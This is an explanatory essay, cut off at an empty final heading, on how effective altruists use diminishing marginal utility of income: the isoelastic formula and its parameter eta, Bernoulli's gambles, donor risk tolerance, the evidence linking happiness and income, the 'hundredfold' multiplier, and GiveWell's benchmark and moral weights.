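# Diminishing marginal utility of income and wealth in effective altruist reasoning

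## What the premise says and how to calculate with it

The diminishing marginal utility of income is the principle that an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being the more that person already has. Economists have relied on it since the eighteenth century, at first to explain why sensible people turn down fair bets. Effective altruists, who try to find out with evidence and arithmetic how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, use it to compare gifts to rich and poor people and to decide how much weight economic growth deserves against other goals. They often assume, more specifically, that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. That is one case of a more general formula with one free number, and quite a few conclusions depend on the value chosen for it.

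### The formula

Suppose one person lives on $1,000 a year and another on $4,000, and each receives one more dollar. Marginal utility is the extra well-being that this dollar brings. The principle implies only that the poorer person gets more of it. To work out how much more, economists commonly use isoelastic utility (also called CRRA utility, for constant relative risk aversion):

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1

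Here c is consumption, u is well-being, and η (eta) sets how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The logarithm applies at η = 1, where the first expression would divide by zero. When η is above 1, the formula gives negative values, but this doesn't affect comparisons of gifts, which need only the differences between levels of well-being.

Marginal utility is the slope of this curve, c^(−η). Dividing the slope at the poorer person's consumption by the slope at the richer person's shows that a dollar is worth (rich consumption ÷ poor consumption)^η times as much to the poorer person. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the inverse form of this rule in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *The value of money going to different groups* (2017), where a dollar given to someone with k times as much consumption is worth (1/k)^η as much. For the pair above, k is 4, so the dollar is worth the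 same to both at η = 0, 4 times as much to the poorer person at η = 1, and 16 times as much at η = 2. Ord puts most estimates of η between 1 and 2, a range that changes the result fourfold even for two people this close in consumption.

With logarithmic utility, doubling anyone's consumption adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to their utility, wherever they start. For other values of η, the utility gained from a doubling is proportional to c^(1−η), so at η = 2 doubling the consumption of the person on $1,000 does four times as much good as doubling that of the person on $4,000.

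The working rule holds only for small gifts, because marginal utility falls as the recipient gets more money. If the first person receives $1,000 and η = 1, the benefit under the rule is 1,000 dollars times a marginal utility of 1/1,000, which is 1.0. The logarithm gives ln 2,000 − ln 1,000 = 0.69, so the rule overstates the benefit by 44%. For the second person, the same gift is worth 0.22, compared with 0.25 under the rule. The true ratio between the two benefits is therefore 3.1 rather than 4, and at η = 2 it is 10 rather than 16. For a $10 gift to the first person, the error is half a percent, which is negligible.

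The input to the formula is consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses in a year. Ord prefers consumption to income, which is what the person earns, because consumption includes home-grown food and spending from savings, and excludes money saved. Analysts use income instead when they have no consumption data. Wealth is a stock that pays for future consumption, so analysts cannot enter it directly into a formula that covers a single year.

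Prices also matter. If goods cost p times as much in one country, an income of y buys y/p of consumption and an extra dollar buys only 1/p, so the dollar is worth y^(−η) × p^(η−1). At η = 1 the price term drops out. Ord's paper had treated it as always dropping out, and *Correction to "The Value Of Money Going to Different Groups"* (2023) points out that it does so only when η = 1. At η = 2, if two people have the same dollar income, an extra dollar does more good for the one facing higher prices, because that person is poorer in real terms.

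### Gambles

The same curve also determines how a person should treat risk, which was its first use. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published a Latin paper, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). It opens with a lottery ticket that has equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought that a very poor man with such a ticket should sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man should buy it at that price. To account for both, he proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already owns. This gives a marginal utility of 1/c and therefore a logarithmic utility curve. On that curve, paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket makes sense only for a buyer who has at least 49,500.

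Bernoulli's argument for inverse proportion is thin. He compared a man who has 100,000 ducats with another who has 100,000 half-ducats, and assumed it was clear that a ducat means to the first what a half-ducat means to the second. Anyone who doubts that equal percentage gains matter equally will doubt that step too. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. His formula uses wealth where later writers use a year's consumption, but he counted earning power as part of wealth. A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would not give up begging for fifty, so in Bernoulli's sense his wealth is more than fifty ducats.

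To value a gamble, Bernoulli averaged the utilities of the possible outcomes, whereas earlier mathematicians had averaged the amounts of money. Economists call Bernoulli's average "expected utility", and his rule is to choose the option with the most of it. Under this rule, the bend in the utility curve is enough to produce risk aversion, which is the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. For example, an even chance of doubling or halving one's consumption raises it by 25% on average. At η = 1, the expected change in utility is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln ½ = 0, so the gamble is no better than keeping one's current consumption. At η = 2, the gamble is as bad as a certain cut of 20%, so it is better to refuse it.

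| η | Value of $1 to the person on $1,000, relative to the person on $4,000 | The same for a gift of $1,000 | Sure consumption as good as an even chance of doubling or halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 125% of the present level |
| ½ | 2 | 1.8 | 112.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 80% |

How much a bet hurts a gambler depends on his wealth. In Bernoulli's example, betting 50 ducats on a fair game is equivalent to losing 13 ducats for a player who has 100, but only about 6 for a player who has 200. The same reasoning applies to insurance. A merchant with 10,000 rubles of goods at sea and a 5% risk of shipwreck should pay an 800-ruble premium if his other wealth is less than 5,043 rubles, and anyone with more than 14,243 rubles can sensibly sell him the policy.

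A puzzle about a coin prompted the paper. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible throw adds half a ducat to Paul's average winnings, so the average is infinite, yet any reasonable person would gladly sell Paul's place for 20 ducats. With the logarithm, the game is worth about 3 ducats to someone who owns 10 and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer reached a similar answer some years earlier with a square root, the case η = ½, which makes the game worth just under 3 ducats.

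People can also infer η from someone's choices. In the forum thread on *The value of money going to different groups*, Ord gave the example of someone who is indifferent between a sure salary of $50,000 and an even chance of $25,000 or $100,000. That person's η is 1. A commenter objected that the method relies heavily on the assumption that people maximise expected utility.

### Why donors can take more risk, and which donors cannot

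A donor, unlike a consumer, can add another recipient. On the logarithmic scale, giving $1,000 to one person living on $1,000 is worth 0.69. Giving $10 each to a hundred such people is worth 0.995, and a second $1,000 split among a hundred more is worth another 0.995. As long as there are more people in the same position, twice the money does twice the good. A donor who cares about the total good should then be close to risk-neutral, or nearly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000.

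Carl Shulman drew career advice from this in *Salary or startup*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2012. He used data on American startups with venture capital from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward. The average founding team's stake came to $9.2 million, but two thirds of the stakes were worth less than $1 million. For someone who wants the money for consumption, that prospect is worth a sure $2.0 million at η = 1 and $0.9 million at η = 2. For someone who plans to donate the money, it is worth much nearer the full $9.2 million, because each extra vaccine still protects another child at a scale of spending where a personal purchase, such as a tenth Ferrari, would add little. Shulman added that this holds only if the donations do not use up the best opportunities in the cause.

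That condition matters sooner than it seems to. In *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013), Paul Christiano starts from the risk-neutral position but points out that donors' fortunes rise and fall together. If markets do 10% better, roughly 10% more money reaches a given cause, whether the cause has a million donors or one. A small donor who holds ordinary shares therefore has most to give when other donors do too and the best projects are already funded, so the relevant curve is the one for the whole cause. Being small helps only with risks that other donors do not share, such as those of a startup. Christiano still favours risky assets, arguing that shares have historically paid well enough to suit even an investor with logarithmic utility, and that most causes have flatter curves than that.

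People disagree about how flat the curve is. Brian Tomasik (2013) guessed that $1 billion in his hands would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, because good projects are hard to find and hired staff would choose differently than he would. If one isoelastic curve covered that whole range, η would be only about 0.1 to 0.2. He thought returns would diminish faster for small new charities, since their first dollars determine whether they exist at all. *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a later forum essay, is more cautious about large causes too, because when markets boom, other funders have more to spend on the poor and the poor have more to spend on themselves, so further improvement costs more. One critic replied in the comments that philanthropists can always help one more household, and that the needs of poor countries track world share prices only loosely. That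 objection is reasonable for cash transfers, but it applies less well to a field with a few dozen organisations and a shortage of people to run them.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, applied the small donor's reasoning to a very large fortune. He told 80,000 Hours (2022) that the world could probably absorb at least $100 billion before a donor risked running out of good uses for money. He completely agreed when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for oneself but "not so crazy" for an altruist, who should want to be more or less risk-neutral.

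But returns start to fall long before good uses run out, and the same interview introduced him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Suppose that everyone else had $10 billion for those projects, and that the good done rose with the logarithm of the total. His bet would turn $20 billion into either $30 billion or $10 billion, with equal probability. That is as bad as losing $2.7 billion for certain, and he would need a 63% chance of winning to break even. If a donor to the same projects staked $10,000 on a coin flip that nobody else had bet on, the bet would be as bad as losing a quarter of a cent.

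FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's entire staff resigned, as 80,000 Hours recorded in its notes to the episode. Wiblin later published clarifications of his views on diminishing returns. The collapse involved fraud as well as risk, so it is poor evidence about how returns diminish. But it shows that the example of $20 billion or nothing is incomplete, because a failed venture can leave customers and grantees worse off than if it had never existed.

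### One number for people, years and gambles

The formula uses a single η to rank gifts to different people, value gambles and compare years. The value of doubling someone's consumption is proportional to c^(1−η), so it falls by about (η−1)g a year when consumption grows at a rate g. With 3% growth, it falls by about 3% a year at η = 2 and stays constant at η = 1. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023) recommends this formula to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose estimates many effective altruists follow, and advises it to use the same η everywhere.

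Using inconsistent values of η has odd results. Founders Pledge borrows GiveWell's framework, and Nico, a researcher there, noticed that both organisations use η = 1 to compare people and a higher value to compare years. In GiveWell's model of one deworming charity, doubling the $2,500 income that people in Madagascar will reach only decades from now counts for about 30% as much as doubling a $500 income today, while doubling a $2,500 income in Côte d'Ivoire today counts for 100%. Nico shows that mixing the two values can lead an evaluator to prefer doubling a richer person's income over doubling a poorer person's.

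Using the same number for all three comparisons also has a drawback, because they may not share one. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, surveyed more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality between people alive now and inequality over time, and found the three attitudes only weakly correlated. These attitudes can differ because someone may refuse a gamble out of dread of losing, regardless of what the money would buy, or may dislike a falling income more than a low one. Economists already have models that separate risk from time. In the Epstein-Zin preferences that *An Irrelevance Theorem for Risk Aversion and Time-Varying Risk* (2026) analyses, one number covers substitution between years and another covers risk.

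The premise's most important use for charity is comparing different people, which is also the use furthest from Bernoulli's own. He mostly set aside differences of temperament by considering one individual at different levels of wealth. His cousin Nicolas accepted the theory for someone weighing his own prospects, but thought the case was different for a third person who, like a judge, has to value other people's prospects fairly. A donor is in that position. An η that an economist estimates from insurance purchases applies to a donor's comparisons only if a dollar's effect on well-being drove those purchases and follows much the same curve from one person to the next.

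Nicolas's judge might also want to favour the worse off for reasons of justice, which is separate from diminishing marginal utility. Diminishing marginal utility concerns how much well-being a dollar produces, while prioritarianism is the moral view that a given gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The Centre for Effective Altruism paper suggests that a prioritarian can account for this by raising η above its measured value, for example by adding 1. For the people on $1,000 and $4,000, a measured η of 1 makes a dollar worth 4 times as much to the poorer person, and adding 1 multiplies that by another 4. The result is 16, the same as a non-prioritarian would get from a measured η of 2.

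The two would give away cash identically. They would differ over a painkiller that spares either person the same hour of pain, because only the prioritarian has a reason to give it to the poorer one. If a researcher estimates η by asking people what distribution of income they would like to see, the answers may already include a preference for equality, and adding 1 to η would then count that preference twice.

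## How fast the value of money falls, and how to judge the evidence

Surveys of life satisfaction avoid that double counting because people answer questions about their own lives, not about what a fair distribution would look like. They rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10, and separately report their household income. Researchers then look at how the ratings rise with income.

### The straight line

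In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that richer countries are hardly happier than poorer ones. He had few countries to compare, so Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, retested this with surveys from 1946 onwards, four waves of the World Values Survey, a Pew survey of 38,000 people in 44 countries, and the 2006 Gallup World Poll, which covered 132 countries. Gallup asks people to picture a ladder running from the worst possible life for them to the best, and to say which step they are on.

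Stevenson and Wolfers plotted each country's average rating against the logarithm of its GDP per person, adjusted for price differences between countries. The points lay close to a straight line, with a slope of 0.42 in the Gallup data. Ratings are measured in within-country standard deviations, so a country with twice the income of another has an average rating about 0.29 standard deviations higher (0.42 × ln 2). Within countries, the slope between richer and poorer households averaged 0.38. It was between 0.07 and 0.72 in nine out of ten countries, and sampling error probably explains much of that spread. If people mainly cared about being richer than their neighbours, as Easterlin proposed, income would matter much less between countries than within them.

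A straight-line relationship between well-being ratings and log income implies η = 1, because ratings then follow the logarithmic utility curve. The line's steepness cancels out when a donor compares the value of extra money to two people, and only a bend in the line would indicate a different η. If one group had sixteen times the income of another, the slope against log income would be half as steep in the richer group at η = 1.25, a quarter as steep at η = 1.5, and twice as steep at η = 0.75. This reasoning treats ratings as a measure of well-being and income as a measure of consumption.

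Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested the claim, made by several scholars, that income stops mattering to well-being somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 a year. Using Gallup data from 155 countries and three other survey series, they tried cut-offs across that range and found no levelling off. They also compared households within 98 countries, and in 61 of them the slope relating well-being to income was steeper above $15,000 than below it.

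Richard Layard had been one of the main proponents of a $15,000 threshold. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) used 1.5 million Gallup interviews from 2009 to 2019. Within a country, doubling income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points on the ladder, and the slope is similar in poor and rich countries.

| Comparison | Slope among the poorer | Slope among the richer | Richer ÷ poorer |
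|---|---|---|---|
| Countries below and above $15,000 per person, ladder question (Stevenson and Wolfers) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| The same, life satisfaction question (Stevenson and Wolfers) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| People within low-income countries and within high-income countries (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| Low-income and high-income countries, with health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption held fixed (Oparina and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.6 |

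The first two rows are in standard deviations and the others are in ladder points, so only the last column can be compared across all rows. A value of 1 in that column is consistent with η = 1.

The third row comes closest to a donor's question, since a gift changes one household's income without changing the country it lives in. The first two rows point to an η below 1. The United States is ten times as rich as Jamaica and sixty times as rich as Burundi. In their earlier paper, Stevenson and Wolfers calculated that an extra $100 per person would raise measured well-being three times as much in Jamaica as in the United States, and twenty times as much in Burundi. With η = 1 those figures would be ten and sixty, so they imply values of about 0.5 and 0.7. But Stevenson and Wolfers warn that 131 countries are too few to settle the shape of the curve, and their logarithmic version fits only slightly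 better than one in plain dollars.

The fourth row matters more for economic growth than for gifts. Richer countries also tend to be healthier and less corrupt, and if national income helps produce those conditions, holding them fixed hides part of the effect of money. The standard error of the high-income slope in that row is as large as the slope itself, so the estimate is compatible with both zero and the low-income slope. Oparina and colleagues followed countries over time and found no significant link between growth and happiness in the rich ones. But before controlling for the social factors, their estimate for those 28 countries is 1.2 ladder points per unit of log income, with a standard error of 0.8, which is too imprecise to count as evidence of no effect.

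### Whether the curve goes flat

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being, meaning their feelings during the day, stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. They found no such plateau in people's evaluations of their lives as a whole. Plant and Hazell (2021), in *Can money buy happiness*, describe the plateau in emotional well-being as the best-known theory on the subject.

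The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth challenged the plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021). He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, asking how they felt at particular moments and how satisfied they were overall. Both measures rose in a straight line with log income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers and published a joint paper in 2023. They found that happiness rises with log income up to $100,000 at every point of the happiness distribution, but above $100,000 it stops rising significantly for people in the lower part, according to the summary in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* (Rohrer and Wenz, 2024). For the other 80 to 85% of people, happiness keeps rising with income, according to an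 interview in Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier*.

Rohrer and Wenz argue that the joint paper cannot show that money relieves misery only up to an income of $100,000. The unhappiest 15% of people earning $50,000 are different people from the unhappiest 15% earning $200,000, and the paper does not track anyone as their income changes. It also does not adjust for other differences between high and low earners.

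There used to be almost no data on the happiness of the very rich. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues could cite only one earlier sample, 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list who were somewhat happier than average earners living nearby. In the American poll that Stevenson and Wolfers used, all eight people with incomes above $500,000 said they were "very happy". Killingsworth has since compared a broad American sample with two very wealthy groups, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* describes. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reported that millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year. However, CBS News describes the wealthy by their assets, $3 million to $7.9 million, which do not translate directly into a position on the income scale.

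When η is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling but never stops rising, so the lack of a plateau is consistent with η = 1.25 or η = 2 as well as with values of 1 or less. Evidence against the higher values has to show that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, which is hard to establish over a narrow range of incomes. Income doubles four times between $30,000 and $480,000, and at η = 1.25 the last doubling still adds 59% as much well-being as the first. Killingsworth's 2021 finding of equal slopes is therefore more informative about η than his later work on millionaires.

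At the low end of the income scale, the problem is data quality. Oparina and colleagues had over 400,000 respondents in low-income countries, but Gallup asks about income, and a farmer who eats his own crop may report very little. Their regressions also leave out people who report no income. Such errors make the measured slope among the poor too shallow, which could hide an η above 1. Temporary changes in income have the same effect. Stevenson and Wolfers estimate that slopes within countries may need raising by 30 to 90% because much of a year's income variation is temporary and people smooth their spending. If poor farmers' incomes vary more than office workers' salaries, the correction should be larger for farmers.

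There are few experiments with the very poor. The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effects on self-reported well-being, used randomised trials of cash transfers in Kenya to estimate the value of doubling someone's consumption. It called the result preliminary and said it was still unclear how long the effects last and how they spill over onto other people. Trials in one poor population can show that money helps there, but not how the benefit changes between $500 and $50,000.

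### Correlation and cause

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, used a graph by Stevenson and Wolfers in his book *Doing Good Better* (2015) to conclude that an extra $28,000 benefits a typical American worker as much as an extra $220 benefits a poor Indian farmer. In *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments*, Alexey Guzey objected that this inferred causation from a correlation. He gave the example of ice cream sales, which rise with the temperature but don't make the weather warmer. MacAskill warns later in the book that correlation is not causation.

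Guzey is right about the graph, and Stevenson and Wolfers make the same point about their own work. Cheerful people may earn more. Asking people about life satisfaction may prompt them to think about where they rank, which would exaggerate the role of income. Good government may make a country both richer and happier.

Other studies come closer to isolating the effect of money. Oparina and colleagues note that their estimate, about a sixth of a standard deviation per doubling, is very close to results from lottery prizes in Sweden and from identical twins in China. But Donnelly and colleagues describe an older comparison of 137 lottery winners with weaker results. Winners of around $200,000 had more mental stress in the year of the win and only a small improvement in well-being two years later. When Oparina and colleagues followed the same individuals over time in Britain, Australia and Germany,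 the slopes were only a quarter to a half as steep as when they pooled everyone in the same surveys. So money very probably raises well-being, but the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of two to four.

Much of that uncertainty does not affect η, which depends on the ratio between the slopes for rich and poor. If only half of the measured slope is causal at every level of income, that ratio stays the same and so does η. η changes only if the causal share differs between rich and poor. For example, if the whole slope is causal for the poor, but only half of it is for people with sixteen times their income, η is 1.25 instead of 1. The size of income's effect matters much more when a donor weighs money against something else, such as saving a life.

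An experiment by Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022) tests the principle more directly. People in richer and poorer countries received the same $10,000, and happiness rose more in the poorer countries. Happier people earning more cannot explain this result. But $10,000 is a very large sum for a poor household, so the rule for small gifts does not apply, and estimating η would require knowing each recipient's starting consumption.

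### Unequal steps on the ladder

Going from 4 to 5 on the scale may not improve a life as much as going from 7 to 8. If it doesn't, the curve partly reflects how people use the scale. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that their method assumes equal steps, and they call this ad hoc. They defend it by reporting that other ways of coding the answers give national averages that correlate above 0.99 with their own. This supports the ranking of countries, but it doesn't show how much well-being a step represents.

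With a slope of 0.4 ladder points per unit of log income, even a sixteenfold difference in income corresponds to only about 1.1 steps, so unequal steps would have a modest effect on η. If each step represents twice as much well-being as the one below it, well-being rises in proportion to c^(0.4 × ln 2), or c^0.28, and η is 0.72. If each step represents half as much as the one below, η is 1.28. For the same answers to imply η = 2, each step would have to be worth about a twelfth of the one below, which is very hard to believe.

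This calculation assumes that rich and poor people use the ladder in the same way, and I would put more weight on doubts about that assumption. The question asks about the best possible life "for you", and a banker may picture a different one from a farmer. Wording also matters. In one wave of the World Values Survey, Tanzania was one of the two happiest countries but had the lowest life satisfaction. Stevenson and Wolfers found a remark in the survey's notes that the happiness question had caused translation problems.

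### Estimates from choices and spending

Other methods tend to give higher values of η. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008) used happiness surveys without assuming that the curve was logarithmic, and estimated η at somewhat above 1. Acland and Greenberg's meta-analysis, which draws on several methods, gives a higher estimate, though still below 2. Estimates based on choices about risk or saving also reflect people's attitudes to risk and time.

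In *GiveWell's Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor* (2022), Ethan Ligon and Trevor Woolley tried to learn about marginal utility from what poor people buy. They reanalysed a randomised trial in Kenya by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. The trial recorded spending in about 40 categories.

If well-being depended only on total real consumption, rich and poor households facing the same prices would divide their budgets in the same proportions. In fact, food takes up a smaller share as budgets grow, and in the Kenyan data spending on phone airtime responds about twice as strongly to extra money as spending on root vegetables. This rules out log utility of total real consumption (η = 1) as an exact description, but it also rules out every other value of η in the isoelastic formula, so it doesn't favor η = 2 over η = 1. Because rich and poor households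 divide their budgets differently, standard price indices, which mostly reflect what richer households buy, understate the harm to the poor when food becomes more expensive.

Second, Ligon and Woolley estimate λ, the marginal utility of a household's whole budget. They use the principle that a household that spends sensibly gets the same extra utility from the last shilling spent on each good. They measure the gain in welfare by the fall in λ on a logarithmic scale. By that measure, the transfers raised welfare by 47%, while consumption rose by 18%. They conclude that GiveWell should value cash at 2.6 times its current figure.

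This has two problems. First, halving marginal utility is the same as doubling consumption only when η = 1. Second, the 47% measures how much less a household needs its next shilling, not how much better off it is. At η = 2, for example, doubling consumption cuts marginal utility to a quarter, or two halvings, for rich and poor households alike, even though the poor household gains more utility. If marginal utility fell about 2.6 times as fast as consumption rose, η is probably around 2.6 for these households.

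The other problem also undermines that reading. In a footnote, Ligon and Woolley acknowledge that a class of λs fits the same purchases, and that they chose the simplest. A household that maximises ln c will buy the same things as one that maximises c, because whatever raises c also raises ln c, even though η is 1 for the first household and 0 for the second. Spending data show which purchases people prefer, but they cannot show how fast the value of money falls without a further assumption.

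Ligon and Woolley had entered their paper in a contest for critiques of GiveWell's analyses. Out of 49 entries, GiveWell gave it one of eight honorable mentions, each worth $5,000. GiveWell said that every prize-winner had raised issues worth considering, but that it did not agree with all of their criticisms. It replied in detail only to the two first-prize entries. It expected the contest to shift some money between programs, but not to change its list of recommended charities.

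### Values to try

For comparing people, η = 1 is a reasonable starting point, because the best survey comparisons, which are between people in the same country, give about the same slope in rich and poor countries. A careful user should also try 1.5 and 2, since badly measured incomes among the poor could hide a steeper fall and other methods often give values in that range. A value of 0.7 is also worth trying, as the comparison between Burundi and the United States implies roughly that. If one person consumes ten times as much as another, a dollar is worth 5 times as much to the poorer person at η = 0.7, 10 times at 1, 32 times at 1.5 and 100 times at 2. Ligon and Woolley's figures, read as an η of 2.6, would make it about 400 times, but that value depends so heavily on their choice of λ that it is useful only as a stress test.

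## Comparing gifts to people with different incomes

MacAskill's comparison of the American worker and the Indian farmer supports the best-known claim that effective altruists have drawn from log utility. This claim, which he calls the 100x multiplier, is that people in rich countries should expect to do at least 100 times as much good for others as for themselves. A dollar does 127 times as much good for the farmer, whose income is $220, as for the worker, whose income is $28,000, and MacAskill rounds this down to 100. In an endnote that *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments* reproduces, he calls this figure a baseline because some causes may offer better opportunities than global poverty.

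### What the hundredfold figure assumes

The ratio depends on how MacAskill adjusted the incomes for prices. Poverty statistics usually include this adjustment. In the forum post *1.4 billion people live on less than $1.25 per day* (2013), he explained that living on $1.25 a day means consuming what $1.25 would have bought in the United States in 2005, not what it would buy in Kenya. *Updated References & Errata* (MacAskill, 2025) says that all dollar figures in the book's tenth anniversary edition are at purchasing power parity. It doesn't show how he arrived at the original $220.

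Donors spend ordinary dollars, which buy more in poor countries. In Rwanda, a $1,100 transfer to a household of 4.3 people comes to $256 each, which GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) values at $715 in 2017 PPP dollars. Each dollar therefore buys about 2.8 PPP dollars' worth of goods. If MacAskill's $220 is already adjusted for prices, then at prices like these a donor's dollar does about 360 times as much good for the farmer at η = 1, and about 45,000 times as much at η = 2. If he converted the $220 at market exchange rates, the multiple is 127 at η = 1, where prices cancel out, and about 5,800 at η = 2.

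Delivery costs matter much less. According to MacAskill's updated notes, 83 cents of each dollar donated to GiveDirectly reaches recipients, which would lower the figure from 127 to 106.

Later versions of the argument use rounder or newer incomes. 80,000 Hours' *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact* compares about $800 a year in Kenya with $77,000 for an American graduate, a ratio of 96. Giving What We Can's *Can money go 100x further overseas?* (2025) uses $500 and $50,000. With those two incomes, and the same prices for both people, the poorer person gains this many times as much as the richer one:

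| η | From $1 each | From $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 | 19 |
| 1 | 100 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 590 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5,050 |

Giving to the poorer person does far more good in every row, so the practical advice is safe. But the claim of "at least" a hundred times is not safe, because an η slightly below 1 brings the figure well under a hundred. If η = 2, the slogan understates the figure by a factor of a hundred.

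Giving What We Can itself warns against reading the multiplier literally, partly because many of the best charities don't hand out money. A bed net, for example, protects a child from malaria without doubling anyone's income. To compare nets with cash, a donor also needs to judge how much income a given improvement in health is worth.

### GiveWell's unit, benchmark and bar

GiveWell counts one unit of value when one person's consumption doubles for one year. It values other increases in proportion to the change in the logarithm of consumption. For example, it expects GiveDirectly's transfers in Rwanda to raise consumption by 76% in the first year, which is worth 0.82 units (ln 1.76 ÷ ln 2).

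GiveWell (2026) compares all programmes with a benchmark, the cost of producing one unit for a person who lives on $2.15 a day in 2017 PPP dollars, which is about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for $333. GiveWell publishes only the result, but its figures for Rwanda give almost the same number. A year at $2.15 a day comes to 785 PPP dollars. At 2.8 PPP dollars to the US dollar, doubling that takes $281 in cash. Transfers make up 85% of GiveDirectly's costs in Rwanda, so the donor pays $330.

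Until November 2025, GiveWell's benchmark was GiveDirectly's main cash programme. In November 2024, GiveWell had published a new estimate of the programme's value, three to four times as high as the old one, mostly because the money also benefits neighbouring households and because recipients' gains looked larger. Keeping the old definition would have cut every other programme's score by the same factor. GiveWell instead defined a benchmark that leaves out health effects and benefits to neighbours, partly because this kept the benchmark's value about the same.

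GiveWell (2025) values averting death and disability using what it calls moral weights. Averting a death counts for 84 units for a newborn, 127 for a child aged one to four, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. Averting the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts for 2.3.

As of May 2026, GiveWell funds programmes that do at least 6 times as much good as the benchmark, or 0.018 units per dollar. A programme exactly at this bar that only averted the deaths of five-year-olds would spend 134 ÷ 0.018, or about $7,400, per death averted. The benchmark is rounded, so the answer is no more precise than "roughly $7,000". At the same bar, the figure for newborns would be about $4,700. If the bar were 10 instead of 6, the figure for five-year-olds would be about $4,500. Real programmes usually have other benefits too, so one at the bar can cost more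 per death averted.

### What η decides and what the moral weights decide

When two programmes prevent deaths at the same ages, the donor only has to compare their costs. Giving What We Can compares the $5,500 it costs to avert a death with bed nets to about $5.4 million for expanding Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. That ratio of about a thousand does not depend on log utility. A comparison between two cash programmes depends heavily on η and hardly at all on the weight given to a death. GiveWell rates GiveDirectly's programme at about 3 times its old estimate in Kenya and 4 times in Malawi, because it thinks Malawian recipients are poorer.

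A comparison between cash and nets depends on both η and the value of consumption relative to life, but more on the second. If every death averted is of a child aged one to four, nets at $5,500 per death score 7.7 times the benchmark from those deaths alone. GiveDirectly in Rwanda scores about 3.3. Moving to η = 2 while keeping the benchmark at $2.15 a day ($785 a year) would raise GiveDirectly only to about 5, still short of the bar, because its recipients' $533 a year is not very far below the benchmark. Doubling the value of consumption relative to life would cut the nets' score to 3.9 and nearly close the gap. GiveWell expects that such a change would lead it to fund more programmes that raise incomes and fewer that save lives.

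The evidence for this exchange rate is weak. In early 2019 GiveWell's weights, which came mainly from its staff, were 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for preventing an adult's. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents valued lives more highly relative to income than the staff had, and valued children's lives much more highly than adults'. GiveWell moved both weights to 100 and later varied them by age, using a survey of about 70 of its largest donors. It describes the result as unsatisfactory and partly ad hoc.

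The hardest answers to use came from people who refused to trade lives for cash at all. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* reports that about 38% of respondents in 2019 chose saving children's lives over every cash amount offered, up to $10 million. No finite exchange rate fits these answers, and taking them at face value would enormously increase the weight placed on preventing a death. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought a decent person should give.

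GiveWell therefore paid for new pilots in Kenya and India in 2025. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, interviewers tried more thorough comprehension checks, gave people time to think, and used scoring rules meant to reward honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent. The Kenyan results were close to those of 2019, and about a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash recipients would outweigh one more child's life. IDinsight concluded that the 2019 method remains the best for this trade-off. When IDinsight asked about access to family planning instead, nearly everyone refused to trade it for cash.

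Before the pilots, GiveWell estimated a 70% chance that it would fund a larger survey afterwards, and a 15% chance that such a survey would change the weight on a young child's death by more than half. A change that large would move the $7,400 limit below $3,700 or above $11,100.

### The same comparison on Open Philanthropy's scale

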